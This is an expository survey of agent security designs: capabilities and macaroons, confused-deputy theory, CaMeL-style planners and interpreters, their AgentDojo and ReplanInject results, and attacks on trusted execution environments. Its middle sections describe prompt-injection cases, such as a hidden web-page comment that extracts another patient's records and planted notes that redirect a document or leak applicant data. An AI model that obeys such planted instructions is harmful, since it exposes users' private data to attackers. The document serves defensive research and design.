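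*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "chunk ∈ {100..500}")

The new macaroon contains *n*, the caveat and *s*₁, but not *s*₀. The recipient can add another caveat, such as read-only access, by using *s*₁ as the next key. They can't remove the first caveat, because that would require *s*₀, which nobody can feasibly work out from *s*₁.

When a request arrives with the new macaroon, the service uses *n* to find *K* and repeats both calculations. If someone has changed "500" to "900", the result won't match the signature. The service also checks the request against the caveat, so a request for chunk 235 succeeds, while one for chunk 600 fails even though the signature is valid.

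The holder can do all this without contacting the service or running a proxy. A caveat can also require proof from a third party, such as proof that the user has logged in as Bob at a separate login service. Whoever adds the caveat creates a new key and encrypts one copy for the login service and another for the storage service. After checking Bob's login, the login service uses the key to issue a second macaroon as proof. The storage service decrypts its copy of the key and uses it to verify the proof. The two services need no relationship with each other, and the login service doesn't have to reveal Bob's name to the storage service.

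A drawback is that only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, since verification requires *K*, and anyone with *K* could rewrite the caveats. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally defines the security of macaroons. Birgisson and colleagues report that López-Alt's proofs showed that the encryption used for third-party caveats must also detect tampering.

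### What an agent can copy

Macaroons are bearer credentials, so they do not provide use-only access. An agent that has one in its sandbox can leak it, and anyone who copies it can use it within the same caveats. Tight caveats, such as a lifetime of a few seconds and a single network address, make a copy less useful but do not prevent copying.

A runtime, the system that executes a program, can keep an object reference out of the program's reach. The program may then know the reference only by its position in a protected list, such as three. If it prints that number, a reader can't use it elsewhere, because the third entry in another program's list is something else. The program can use the reference through the runtime or pass it along an existing connection, but unlike a key, the reference can't be turned into text that works elsewhere.

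Miller and colleagues argue that critics of capabilities often missed this difference. In 1984, Boebert argued that capability systems couldn't stop secrets from leaking to people with lower security clearance. A low-clearance program with permission to write to a low-security file could save that permission in the file. A high-clearance program allowed to read the file could then pick up the permission and use it to write secrets there. The attack works only if capabilities can travel wherever data can, and most capability systems control the two separately.

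This separation is useful for agents because a language model outputs text. If the harness holds the references and gives the model only labels for them, planted instructions can still make the model request an action, but they can't make it write out a reference that someone else could use.

References between machines do have to become bits. In the system that Miller's thesis describes, the runtime gives each object it shares with other machines a random number too long to guess. Anyone who knows the number can use the object, so Miller calls it a Swiss number, after the popular idea of Swiss bank accounts. A program using the object remotely has only a local stand-in, while its runtime stores the number and sends it over an encrypted connection after checking the other machine's identity. This resembles a broker holding a bearer token, because a copyable secret exists and the program's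 isolation from the runtime keeps it safe.

Whether something follows the capability model therefore doesn't depend on whether an agent can copy it. In *Comparing capability systems*, an online discussion between Karp and Miller (2026), Miller distinguishes the access-control model from the technology that implements it, and Karp lists OAuth tokens as one such technology. A designer who wants both narrow authority and secrecy can keep a narrow token in a broker and give the agent only a session handle, as CapSeal does.

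### Are capabilities just access lists?

Most operating systems use access lists, which record who may use each resource. Many computer scientists have considered these equivalent to capabilities. They imagine permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. An access list stores one column and a capability list stores one row, so a full set of either contains the same information.

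Miller and colleagues object that the table shows permissions only at a single moment. Security also depends on how the permissions can change and on how programs refer to resources. They compare four models on seven properties, and the models differ mainly on four of them.

| Property | Access lists | Capabilities as copyable keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a resource always conveys the right to use it | No | No | Yes |
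| A program must select the authority it uses | No | Yes | Yes |
| A resource can itself hold and use authority | Unspecified | No | Yes |
| A program needs access to a recipient before passing on authority | Unspecified | No | Yes |

The "no" in the top row is the only one that access lists can't avoid. The list is stored with the resource, so a program has to ask for the resource by a separate name, and anyone can supply a name. The other two rows that distinguish keys from object capabilities explain two of the old complaints. Alice's forwarder works only if an object can hold its own authority, and isolating a program works only if the program can't hand its authority to strangers. A macaroon's holder can send it to anybody, as with the copyable keys.

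In a reply on a cryptography mailing list, Gutmann (2015) compared the paper to a hypothetical "Monorail Myths Demolished", arguing that an author can demolish any myth with carefully picked examples and theoretical solutions that don't have to work in practice. This is a fair criticism of the practical case for capabilities, which relies heavily on systems that never displaced access lists. Hardy reported that capability systems were usually smaller than their access-list equivalents and performed very well, but he was a senior architect at the company behind one of them. The criticism doesn't affect the narrower claim that the two models differ, because that claim can be settled mathematically.

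### Which confused-deputy attacks capabilities prevent

*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) compares two alternative sets of rules for a very small programming language. In this language, each memory location has an owner, and each piece of code runs with some level of authority. Under the access-control rules, the system checks the code's authority whenever the code writes to a location. Under the capability rules, the system stops the code from obtaining a write reference that it isn't allowed to use.

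They proved that the access-control rules permit everything the capability rules permit, and more. For example, only the access-control rules let a program store a write reference to a location it may not change, provided it never uses the reference. Both sets of rules prevent code from writing directly to locations beyond its authority. The proof concerns capability systems with an explicit policy on who may hold which reference, whereas many simpler systems let any program use whatever reference it receives.

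The researchers also gave what they believed to be the first formal definition of freedom from confused-deputy attacks. It requires that, for every location an attacker wants to change, the attacker either can't influence the final value or could have written that value directly, without a deputy.

Capabilities prevent the attack on Hardy's compiler, because the customer can't obtain a reference to the billing file. But they don't prevent every confused-deputy attack, and Rajani and colleagues give counterexamples to earlier claims that they do. In one, trusted code already has a reference to a protected location and copies an attacker-controlled value into it. A web server that passes an attacker's text into a database could fail this way. In another, the attacker controls a true-or-false value that determines which of two numbers the trusted code writes. The attacker supplies no reference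 in either case, so the capability rules don't block the attack.

Capabilities do prevent every attack if neither the trusted code nor the initial memory contains a reference to a location the attacker wants to change. The researchers concede that these conditions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Hardy's compiler, for example, needs its reference to the statistics file.

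As an alternative, Rajani and colleagues propose tracking provenance. The system labels each value by the least trusted source that influenced it, and refuses to write low-labeled values to protected locations. If the labels also cover indirect influence, as in the true-or-false example, this prevents every attack without restricting the program. Programmers can exempt code that is supposed to act on untrusted input, such as code that calculates a customer's bill from the program the customer submitted. But full tracking requires more computation while the program runs, and it blocks some harmless programs.

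This result matters for agents, although the proofs concern only a small formal language. The documentation agent needs a reference for filing issues, and planted text can influence what it writes in them. Object capabilities can keep the attacker away from the private repositories, but they can't prevent misuse of the access the owner has granted. Agent designers have therefore also tried tracking where data came from, as CaMeL does with labels.

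### Capability designs for agents

Little experimental evidence so far supports capability designs in agents. CapSeal has the most measurements of the designs discussed here, and in its tests it prevented misuse no better than systems that gave the agent the secret. Each of the others is a proposal or rests on a single worked case.

Semgrep's proposal addresses how agents accumulate authority. An agent connected to a file system, a database, an email account and a command line can use all four at any time, so instructions planted in an email can lead it to run a command on the user's machine. Semgrep proposes extending A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, so that agents request capabilities for each task. An agent asked to summarise quarterly reports would request read access to one folder for five minutes. If a report contained an order to delete files, the server would refuse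 the deletion because the agent would have no capability to delete.

Semgrep's example works because the agent asks for its capability before it reads the malicious report. An already hijacked agent could ask for more, and only the server's policy or a person's refusal would stop it. Semgrep also leaves the token format open, so servers could issue macaroons, which an agent could copy, or references that mean something only to the server. The proposal includes no measurements.

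*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes signed tokens that agents can weaken and pass to one another. In its example, a user gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000 for a trip to Paris. The coordinator gives a flight agent a token that lets it search for flights and reserve seats for up to $1,500, but not pay for them. Once the user approves the plan, the coordinator revokes the reservation tokens and issues new ones that allow payment. An airline can check the whole chain of tokens to confirm that no agent has given away more authority than it received.

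The private keys stay in a wallet, a separate process outside the model's context that applies its own policies. Each token also names the agent meant to use it, and a service can ask that agent to prove its identity by signing a random message. A stolen token would therefore be much less useful than a stolen macaroon. Subramanian and Sengupta acknowledge that a service that checks tokens offline has difficulty learning that one has been revoked, so they accept the delay of an online check. Comparing tokens is also harder than the budget example suggests. Any service can see that $1,500 is less than $5,000, but according to the proposal, how to decide whether one permission is narrower than another depends on the field. Even a correctly narrowed token would still let a hijacked flight agent reserve the wrong flight.

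Ntousakis uses the word "capability" more loosely in the SAMOS system. Developers label each tool with the network addresses, files and programs it needs, and with the confidentiality of the data it reads and writes. A gateway between the agent and its tools then tracks the confidentiality of the session. In the GitHub attack, the agent has already read a public issue when it tries to open a private repository, so the gateway blocks the attempt. This is closer to the provenance tracking of Rajani and colleagues than to object capabilities, because the gateway bases its decisions on what the agent has read. In the thesis, Ntousakis tests SAMOS only on this case. The same rule would block a legitimate task that needed a public issue and a private file in one session. People also have to write all the labels by hand.

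The security company Quarkslab built a deliberately vulnerable medical assistant to demonstrate the confused deputy problem in an agent. The model, Claude 3 Haiku from 2024, could look up a patient's history by supplying a patient number. A user logged in as one patient asked for another's records and got them. Quarkslab then added a sentence to the model's instructions telling it to look up only the logged-in patient. The direct request then failed, but the model still returned the other patient's records when an uploaded web page contained a hidden comment designed to obtain them.

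Quarkslab fixed the problem in the lookup tool. One version of the fix compares the requested patient number with the logged-in patient's number. A shorter version takes no patient number from the model and always uses the one from the login session. The shorter version applies the capability principle on a small scale, because the model can no longer specify another patient.

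## Can an agent handle data it never reads?

Quarkslab's repaired lookup tool takes the patient number from the login session, so nothing the model reads can change it. Other designers have tried to extend this protection to everything an agent fetches. They keep emails, files and web pages away from the model that chooses the agent's actions, so that instructions planted in them can't mislead it. Unlike a broker, which hides a secret to protect it, these designs hide data to protect the agent.

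The model still has to direct what happens to the data, so it works with opaque references, which are names it can pass to tools without seeing the data they stand for. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose software stores each tool result under a new name and shows the model only that name. If the model later uses the name in a tool call, the software swaps in the stored value. This lets an agent forward a report without its model reading it.

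### Two models and a controller

Summarising the report is harder, because some model has to read it. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never reads untrusted content. The quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, carries out the models' requests and stores the data.

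Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email, which the controller stores as $VAR1. The next command is to summarize $VAR1, so the controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the output as $VAR2. The privileged model then sends a command to display $VAR2 to the user. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model receives it, and that model can't delete anything.

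Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model. Several later designs depend on this exception.

Willison also called his own proposal "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker could also use a poisoned summary to persuade the user to copy private data into the attacker's website.

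### A document for Bob

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a further weakness. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, using the paper's example. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model can plan the steps without reading the notes, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from them. Text planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return an attacker's address, so the agent follows the right plan but sends the document to the attacker.

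The DeepMind researchers' system, CaMeL, addresses this by tracking where every value came from. The privileged model, or planner, first writes the whole plan as a program in restricted Python, using only the user's request and trusted information such as tool descriptions. A custom interpreter then runs the program. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Values computed from other values inherit their labels.

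| Step in the plan | What the planner sees | What the interpreter holds |
|---|---|---|
| Find the meeting notes | The name *notes* | The full text, labelled with its source |
| Extract Bob's address | The name *address* | An address, labelled as derived from the notes |
| Extract the document's name | The name *title* | A title, labelled as derived from the notes |
| Fetch the document | The name *document* | The file and the people allowed to read it |
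| Email *document* to *address* | The two names | Both values and all their labels |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives a suitable rule for the last step, which forbids emailing private data to anyone not authorised to read it. If the document's permitted readers include Bob, the interpreter allows the email to his real address. It blocks an email to an attacker's address because that address isn't on the list. Willison describes a simpler rule that allows email to known, trusted addresses and requires the user's approval for any other.

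If the planted text changed the document's title to that of another file Bob may read, neither rule would detect the change, and Bob would get the wrong document.

### How the labels differ from object capabilities

CaMeL is short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", but its capabilities are labels that don't work like object capabilities. An object capability gives the program holding it the right to use an object, while a CaMeL label grants no rights. The planner can name any available tool in its program, and the interpreter uses the labels to decide whether a particular call may go ahead.

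Labels also follow data through a computation. In one scheme that Costa and colleagues describe, a summary of two files may go only to people who are allowed to read both. An object capability can control who opens a file, but it doesn't label the text read from that file. CaMeL's labels are therefore closer to the provenance tracking that Rajani and colleagues proposed for attacks that object capabilities don't stop.

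*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) suggests a way to connect the two. A system can treat a capability as a value labelled "trusted", and sensitive tools can require such a value before they run.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, Slack workspace and travel service. Its attacks are prompt injections in the data that tools return. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark. In later reruns, CaMeL again effectively blocked the attacks, but agents completed far fewer tasks with it than without it.

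*Trident* (2026), which introduces a rival system, reruns CaMeL with GPT-4.1. Without a defence, the agent completed 82.5% of tasks when nobody attacked it, and 34.1% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 42.3% of tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks and completed 29 of the 97 tasks.

Garby and colleagues separated the effect of the fixed plan from that of the policies. They ran the 16 banking tasks three times each with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs with its policies off and 18 with them on. Among the attacked runs that finished, one of 240 attacks succeeded without policies and none did with them. Results were similar with another model, MiMo-v2.5, where four of 382 attacks succeeded without policies and none did with them. The sample is small, but on these tasks the policies stopped a handful of attacks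 and reduced the number of completed runs by almost half.

The fixed plan does so well because about two-thirds of the banking suite's combinations of task and attack require a tool call or file read that no sensible plan for the task would contain. Summarizing recent transactions, for example, doesn't involve sending money. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would presumably focus on the values in the plan, so the benchmark probably understates how much the policies help.

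A fixed plan can also give the data too much control. In one banking task, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions. With policies off, the planner sometimes wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents could trigger any action.

AgentDojo now measures the drawbacks of these defences better than their benefit. In the *Trident* tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack without any defence, and GPT-5.5 did the same in a version of the benchmark that Peters-Gill and colleagues built. They warn that stronger attacks, adapted to the target, succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition.

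### When the content decides the next step

CaMeL's planner has to commit to a plan before seeing any data. This is enough for tasks that Costa and colleagues call data-independent, meaning that a single sequence of actions completes the task whatever the stored data is. Forwarding the latest email to a colleague is data-independent because the same steps work whatever the email contains, but completing today's to-do list isn't, because the list determines which tools the agent needs.

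Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are data-dependent, so *Trident* introduces ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks that all require untrusted content. In 43 of them, that content determines part of the plan. In a typical task, the user asks the agent to do whatever a caterer's email requests. CaMeL with GPT-4.1 completed 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, a policy denied a call because it depended on untrusted data, even though the call contained nothing from the attacker. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract what the plan needed. The policies therefore account for more of the failures than the limits of a fixed plan alone would suggest.

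Harmless changes can also break a fixed plan. The position paper *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that a useful agent has to consult updated documentation or switch to a new service address when the old one stops working. It calls for agents that can revise their plans without handing control to whoever wrote the new information.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, calls its planner again after each tool call. It hides a result from the planner only if showing it would restrict what the agent could do afterwards. A quarantined model can answer questions about hidden data in a fixed format. Costa and colleagues report that, with suitable policies, FIDES stopped every AgentDojo attack. Under the same enforcement, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model.

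Trident limits how many bits the planner may learn from untrusted text. The planner can ask a second model questions about the text, and a monitor deducts the size of each answer from a budget. A yes-or-no answer uses one bit, and a choice among three known suppliers uses log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Free text uses none, because the planner receives only a name for the text and can't read it. A separate, smaller budget covers signals such as whether a call succeeded. If the budgets add up to *B* bits, and model randomness and user decisions are held fixed, the attacker can choose among at most 2^*B* courses of action. A third model writes the security policies from the user's request before any model reads the untrusted data.

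The researchers proved this limit, but it is loose in practice. The median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for signals, depending on the model. Twenty-four bits would allow almost 17 million courses of action, and the limit does not account for how harmful each one is. The budgets were also too large to stop any run in the main tests. The researchers attribute the results to the sealed text, the policies and the user's approvals.

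| Design | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.5% | 34.1% | 20.2% |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 0.0% | 9.8% |
| FIDES | 25.8% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| FIDES with user approvals | 50.5% | 3.1% | 36.6% |
| Trident | 68.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% |

These figures from *Trident* are for GPT-4.1, with every approval request granted. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals beat Trident on ReplanInject, by 75.2% to 64.4%. Approvals matter a lot for both systems. With GPT-4.1, 4.1% of ReplanInject attacks on Trident succeeded if the user approved everything. In the best case, where the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, none succeeded. Trident cost about 12 cents per AgentDojo run, compared with 3.4 cents for CaMeL and 1.2 cents for the undefended agent.

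Across four models, Trident still completed only 22% to 41% of attacked runs in which the choice of actions depended on the content. When a request is even vaguer, such as "do what Jane's email says", a policy has no basis for distinguishing the user's wishes from an attacker's.

*Kaer* (2026) applies a similar restriction to groups of agents. When a step fails, the agent that carried it out can report only a condition from a predefined list. The system accepts a repaired plan only if it satisfies all the policies or the user explicitly authorises it.

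### Planning for a screen nobody has seen

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that designers first applied fixed plans to small sets of tools whose effects they knew in advance. Fixed plans are harder to apply to an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because a click can do almost anything depending on where it lands.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with branches for whatever the screen might show. A quarantined vision model looks at the screen, another quarantined model checks whether a condition holds, such as the presence of a cookie banner, and the interpreter runs the matching branch. Plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

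They tested this on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop applications. Their version succeeded in 28.4% of first attempts on the 109 tasks used for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent. The paper's headline figure, that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, is based on counting a task as completed if any of five attempts worked, so a real user would need some way to pick the successful plan. Their version used only 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the planner the full history at every step.

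Foerster and colleagues, who include two of CaMeL's authors, respond to the objection about data-dependent tasks by arguing that many of these tasks only seem to depend on data. They argue that a planner can use knowledge of how applications usually behave to prepare for most of what it will encounter, and that better models should make better plans. Peters-Gill and colleagues found some support for this on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

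But better planning can't supply information that exists only in an unread email. On ReplanInject, CaMeL completed about 9% of tasks under attack, whether it used Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-4.1. None of these studies tested the strongest models on such tasks.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. If one agent instructs another, the second agent treats the first as its user, and untrusted text can enter through the instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include a CaMeL author, demonstrated this with three agents that each ran CaMeL without policies. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the applicant database ended up in the message to the notification agent. That agent then also emailed the data to an outside address.

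Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instructions, and the receiving planner gets only names for the data. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance benchmark, the change lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

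### Writing the rules and enforcing them

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users must write and maintain CaMeL's policies, and that people who face constant approval requests may start accepting everything. Both later studies involving CaMeL authors left the policies out. Peters-Gill and colleagues considered any particular choice of policies arbitrary, and Foerster and colleagues saw no practical way to write rules for clicks, which have no fixed meaning. Their results therefore show only the protection and drawbacks of fixed plans without policies.

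Language models may be able to write some of the policies. *Trident* replaced its handwritten general policies with generic ones based on lists of tools, while a model continued to write the rules for each task. Without attacks, task completion fell only from 60.7% to 60.0%, and users faced slightly more requests for approval. Nikolaou and colleagues use a model to turn requirements in ordinary language into formal rules, and check the agent's plan against them before any tool runs. A rule might require approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan could break the rule, the planner receives an example of how and tries again. The check may reject some safe plans because it considers ways for a loop to run that can't actually occur.

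Good policies also depend on accurate labels. Garby and colleagues found that when a secret determined which branch of a program ran, CaMeL's interpreter could leave a value labelled public even though it revealed the secret. They also found that CaMeL retried failed plans outside the part of the system that tracked labels, so repeated refusals could reveal a secret one bit at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits the labelling flaw, but it avoids the leak through retries because it doesn't retry.

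Garby and colleagues built a replacement interpreter and gave a computer-checked proof that it prevents secrets from influencing public results, apart from what a program reveals by failing to finish. Their agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with policies on. This is partly because a command lets the planner declare in advance that it will accept a piece of untrusted data.

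### A correct plan with a false value

No label shows whether a statement is true. In *Trident*'s caterer example, the payment can go only to an account in the company's own supplier records, so a payment to a false account number in the email would fail. But the amount has to come from the email because no trusted record contains it, so an attacker could inflate the invoice up to the policy's $5,000 cap.

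False information can also make an agent follow the wrong branch of its plan. Foerster and colleagues showed that an advertisement disguised as a cookie banner could lead their agent to an attacker's website, because the plan included closing such banners. They tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to check, but some attacks passed both tests. They argue that the fixed plan still rules out any action the planner didn't write, and that to misuse a specific step, such as a bank transfer, an attacker has to predict the plan and may have to deceive the vision model several times.

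Garby and colleagues' agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked it to make a payment according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Debenedetti and colleagues found the same case in their own tests and classed it as an attack CaMeL isn't meant to stop. Without the command to accept untrusted data, Garby and colleagues' agent blocked the attack, but it also couldn't pay a genuine bill from a file.

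## What does confidential computing hide, and from whom?

The brokers and interpreters described so far depend on the machine's operator being honest, because the operator can ordinarily read any program's memory. Confidential computing is meant to block that access by running the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes the result as a separation of roles in which a cloud company runs the chip, a manufacturer such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data.

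A trusted execution environment (TEE) hides its contents from the machine's owner, but not from the code inside, which has to read the data to use it. A TEE can therefore hide data from an agent only if the agent runs outside it.

### How a secret gets into a TEE

The owner of the documentation agent may want to run its broker on a rented server without revealing the GitHub token to the cloud company. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a procedure for AI models that would also work for a token.

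In confidential computing, the processor first isolates the broker's memory from everything else on the machine and encrypts whatever it stores in the memory modules. It also disables the debugging features that an administrator could use to watch the program run. Intel's SGX protects part of a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. The protection has to be in hardware because an administrator could disable or bypass software-only protection.

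When the broker starts, the system measures it by computing a hash of its code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The hardware then produces an attestation, a signed report containing this measurement and a public key that the broker has just generated inside the TEE.

The owner stores the token encrypted and keeps the decryption key in a key management service. The broker sends its report to this service, which checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one the owner expects. If they match, the service encrypts the decryption key with the broker's public key and sends it back. The cloud company's software carries these messages but can't read the decryption key, because the broker's private key never leaves the TEE.

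The measurement shows which code is running, but someone still has to check what that code does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party read the source code and build the program independently to confirm that it matches the published version. Owners also have to revoke access for retired versions. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the server could start an old version with a known flaw, and the key service would still release keys to it.

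If the cloud company hosts the key service, the company or an intruder who takes over the customer's account could bypass the rule on who may decrypt. An owner who runs the service elsewhere avoids that risk, but must then build it securely and check attestation reports correctly.

### Extending the boundary to the GPU

Large language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor, so data must travel between them. Nvidia's H100 GPU can itself act as a trusted execution environment (TEE), decrypting data only in its own private memory, turning off its debugging features and producing its own attestation.

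Designers can deliver data to such a GPU in two ways. They can encrypt it with a key that only the GPU can obtain, so the main processor passes the data along but cannot read it. Or a TEE on the main processor can decrypt the data and encrypt it again for the GPU. If a GPU lacks these features, the designer can give the main processor's TEE exclusive access to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider this option "not airtight", because the data crosses between the chips unencrypted. Models that run on several GPUs also need protection for the links between them.

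Running a language model in a TEE slows it only modestly. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin et al., 2024) reports a slowdown below 7% for most typical queries and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Calculation inside the GPU hardly slowed. Most of the delay came from moving data between the CPU and the GPU, so it mattered less when the GPU had more calculation to do per transfer. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik et al., 2025) reports that throughput fell by 4 to 8% on the H100. On Intel processors without a GPU, the TEE reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased delay by less than 20%. Nvidia has since released newer chips, but even these figures suggest that speed is rarely a good reason to do without a TEE.

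### An agent outside and an agent inside

An agent outside a TEE can call a service inside it without reading what the service holds. The documentation agent would still ask the broker to file an issue, and the broker would use the token inside the TEE. The broker's interface still protects the token from the agent, and the TEE also protects it from the machine's operator.

An agent that summarises a folder of contracts must run inside the TEE with them. It reads everything, so the owner can restrict only what leaves the TEE. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the enclave communicates with the outside through one predefined channel, and a designer could limit what passes through it to, say, a number or a yes-or-no answer.

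Attestation also proves less about an agent than about a broker. People can read a broker's code and work out what it will do. A measurement can cover an agent's software and its model's weights, but nobody can predict from those how the model will respond to every document. If a contract contains planted instructions, the agent may obey them while its attestation stays valid, because the contract arrived after the measurement.

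*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies this arrangement to an old problem in economics. An inventor has to reveal an idea before an investor can judge its value, but the investor can then take it without paying. The inventor may therefore keep quiet, and both lose a worthwhile deal. The paper proposes that each side send an AI agent into a TEE, where the agents can examine the invention and negotiate a price. If they agree, the investor pays and gets the invention. If they don't, the investor's agent can't take what it has read out of the TEE.

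This is an economic model, so it shows what would happen under its assumptions and doesn't test real agents. In the model, a sufficiently secure TEE leads the inventor to disclose everything. If the invention is worth more than the TEE can safely protect, the inventor does better by disclosing part of it than by disclosing nothing. The model also shows that when agents make mistakes, a cap on what the investor's agent may spend and a minimum price for the inventor's agent preserve most of the benefit. Both limits restrict outputs and work even if an agent misjudges the invention completely.

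The model depends on how much a TEE can safely protect, and a series of attacks published in 2025 and 2026 suggests that this is less than many users assumed.

### Attacks that need physical access

A processor stores most of a TEE's data encrypted in separate memory modules. Someone with access to the server can insert an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a module. Researchers have published four notable attacks that use interposers.

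| Attack | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | A key that signs attestation reports | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory |
| Battering RAM (2025) | About $50 | Access to read and change SGX memory; corruption or replay of encrypted memory | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 |
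| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | On TDX, another virtual machine's memory and false attestation reports | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 |

WireTap and TEE.fail only read the memory traffic. The encryption in these servers always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so an observer can learn which ciphertexts stand for which values. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment for reading this traffic at about $170,000, but *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes building it from second-hand parts for under $1,000.

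The other two attacks interfered with the traffic. Battering RAM redirected protected addresses to locations the attacker controlled (The Hacker News, 2025). That doesn't work on DDR5, the newer kind of memory, so *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) made the processor's writes disappear instead. The processor then reads old data as if it were current, and the encryption doesn't reveal the problem because old data still decrypts correctly. On TDX, this attack could copy a victim's memory, but only in the default integrity mode. It could also make the attacker's own virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one, including in TDX's stronger mode.

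Intel and AMD don't plan to fix these weaknesses. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for the same reason. Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change the encryption in current processors, so the weakness will remain for the life of the hardware. DDRop's researchers told both companies about their findings before publishing. Intel had already excluded attacks in which an interposer replays old data in its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM.

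### Attacks from the host software

Other attackers control the server's hypervisor, the program that creates and runs virtual machines, without physically touching the server. A dishonest cloud company has that control from the start, and an intruder might gain it remotely. SEV-SNP is designed mainly to protect virtual machines from the hypervisor, but researchers broke that protection in five ways in 2026.

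| Attack | Control needed | What it exposed | AMD processors affected | AMD's fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Hypervisor | Let the host manipulate programs and bypass logins | EPYC 7003 to 9005 | Microcode from July 2025 |
| Fabricked | Host software | All of a virtual machine's memory, to read or change; forged attestation | EPYC 7003 to 9005 | Firmware, November and December 2025 |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | All of a virtual machine's memory, to read or change | EPYC 8004 to 9005 | Firmware, November and December 2025 |
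| Mior | Hypervisor, start-up firmware and an attached device | All of a virtual machine's memory, to read or change; forged attestation | Shown on an EPYC 9135; some older chips possibly affected | Security firmware in August 2026; platform firmware due in December |
| Skyfall | Hypervisor | Saved processor state and a disk-encryption key | EPYC server processors | Microcode in August 2026; platform firmware due in November |

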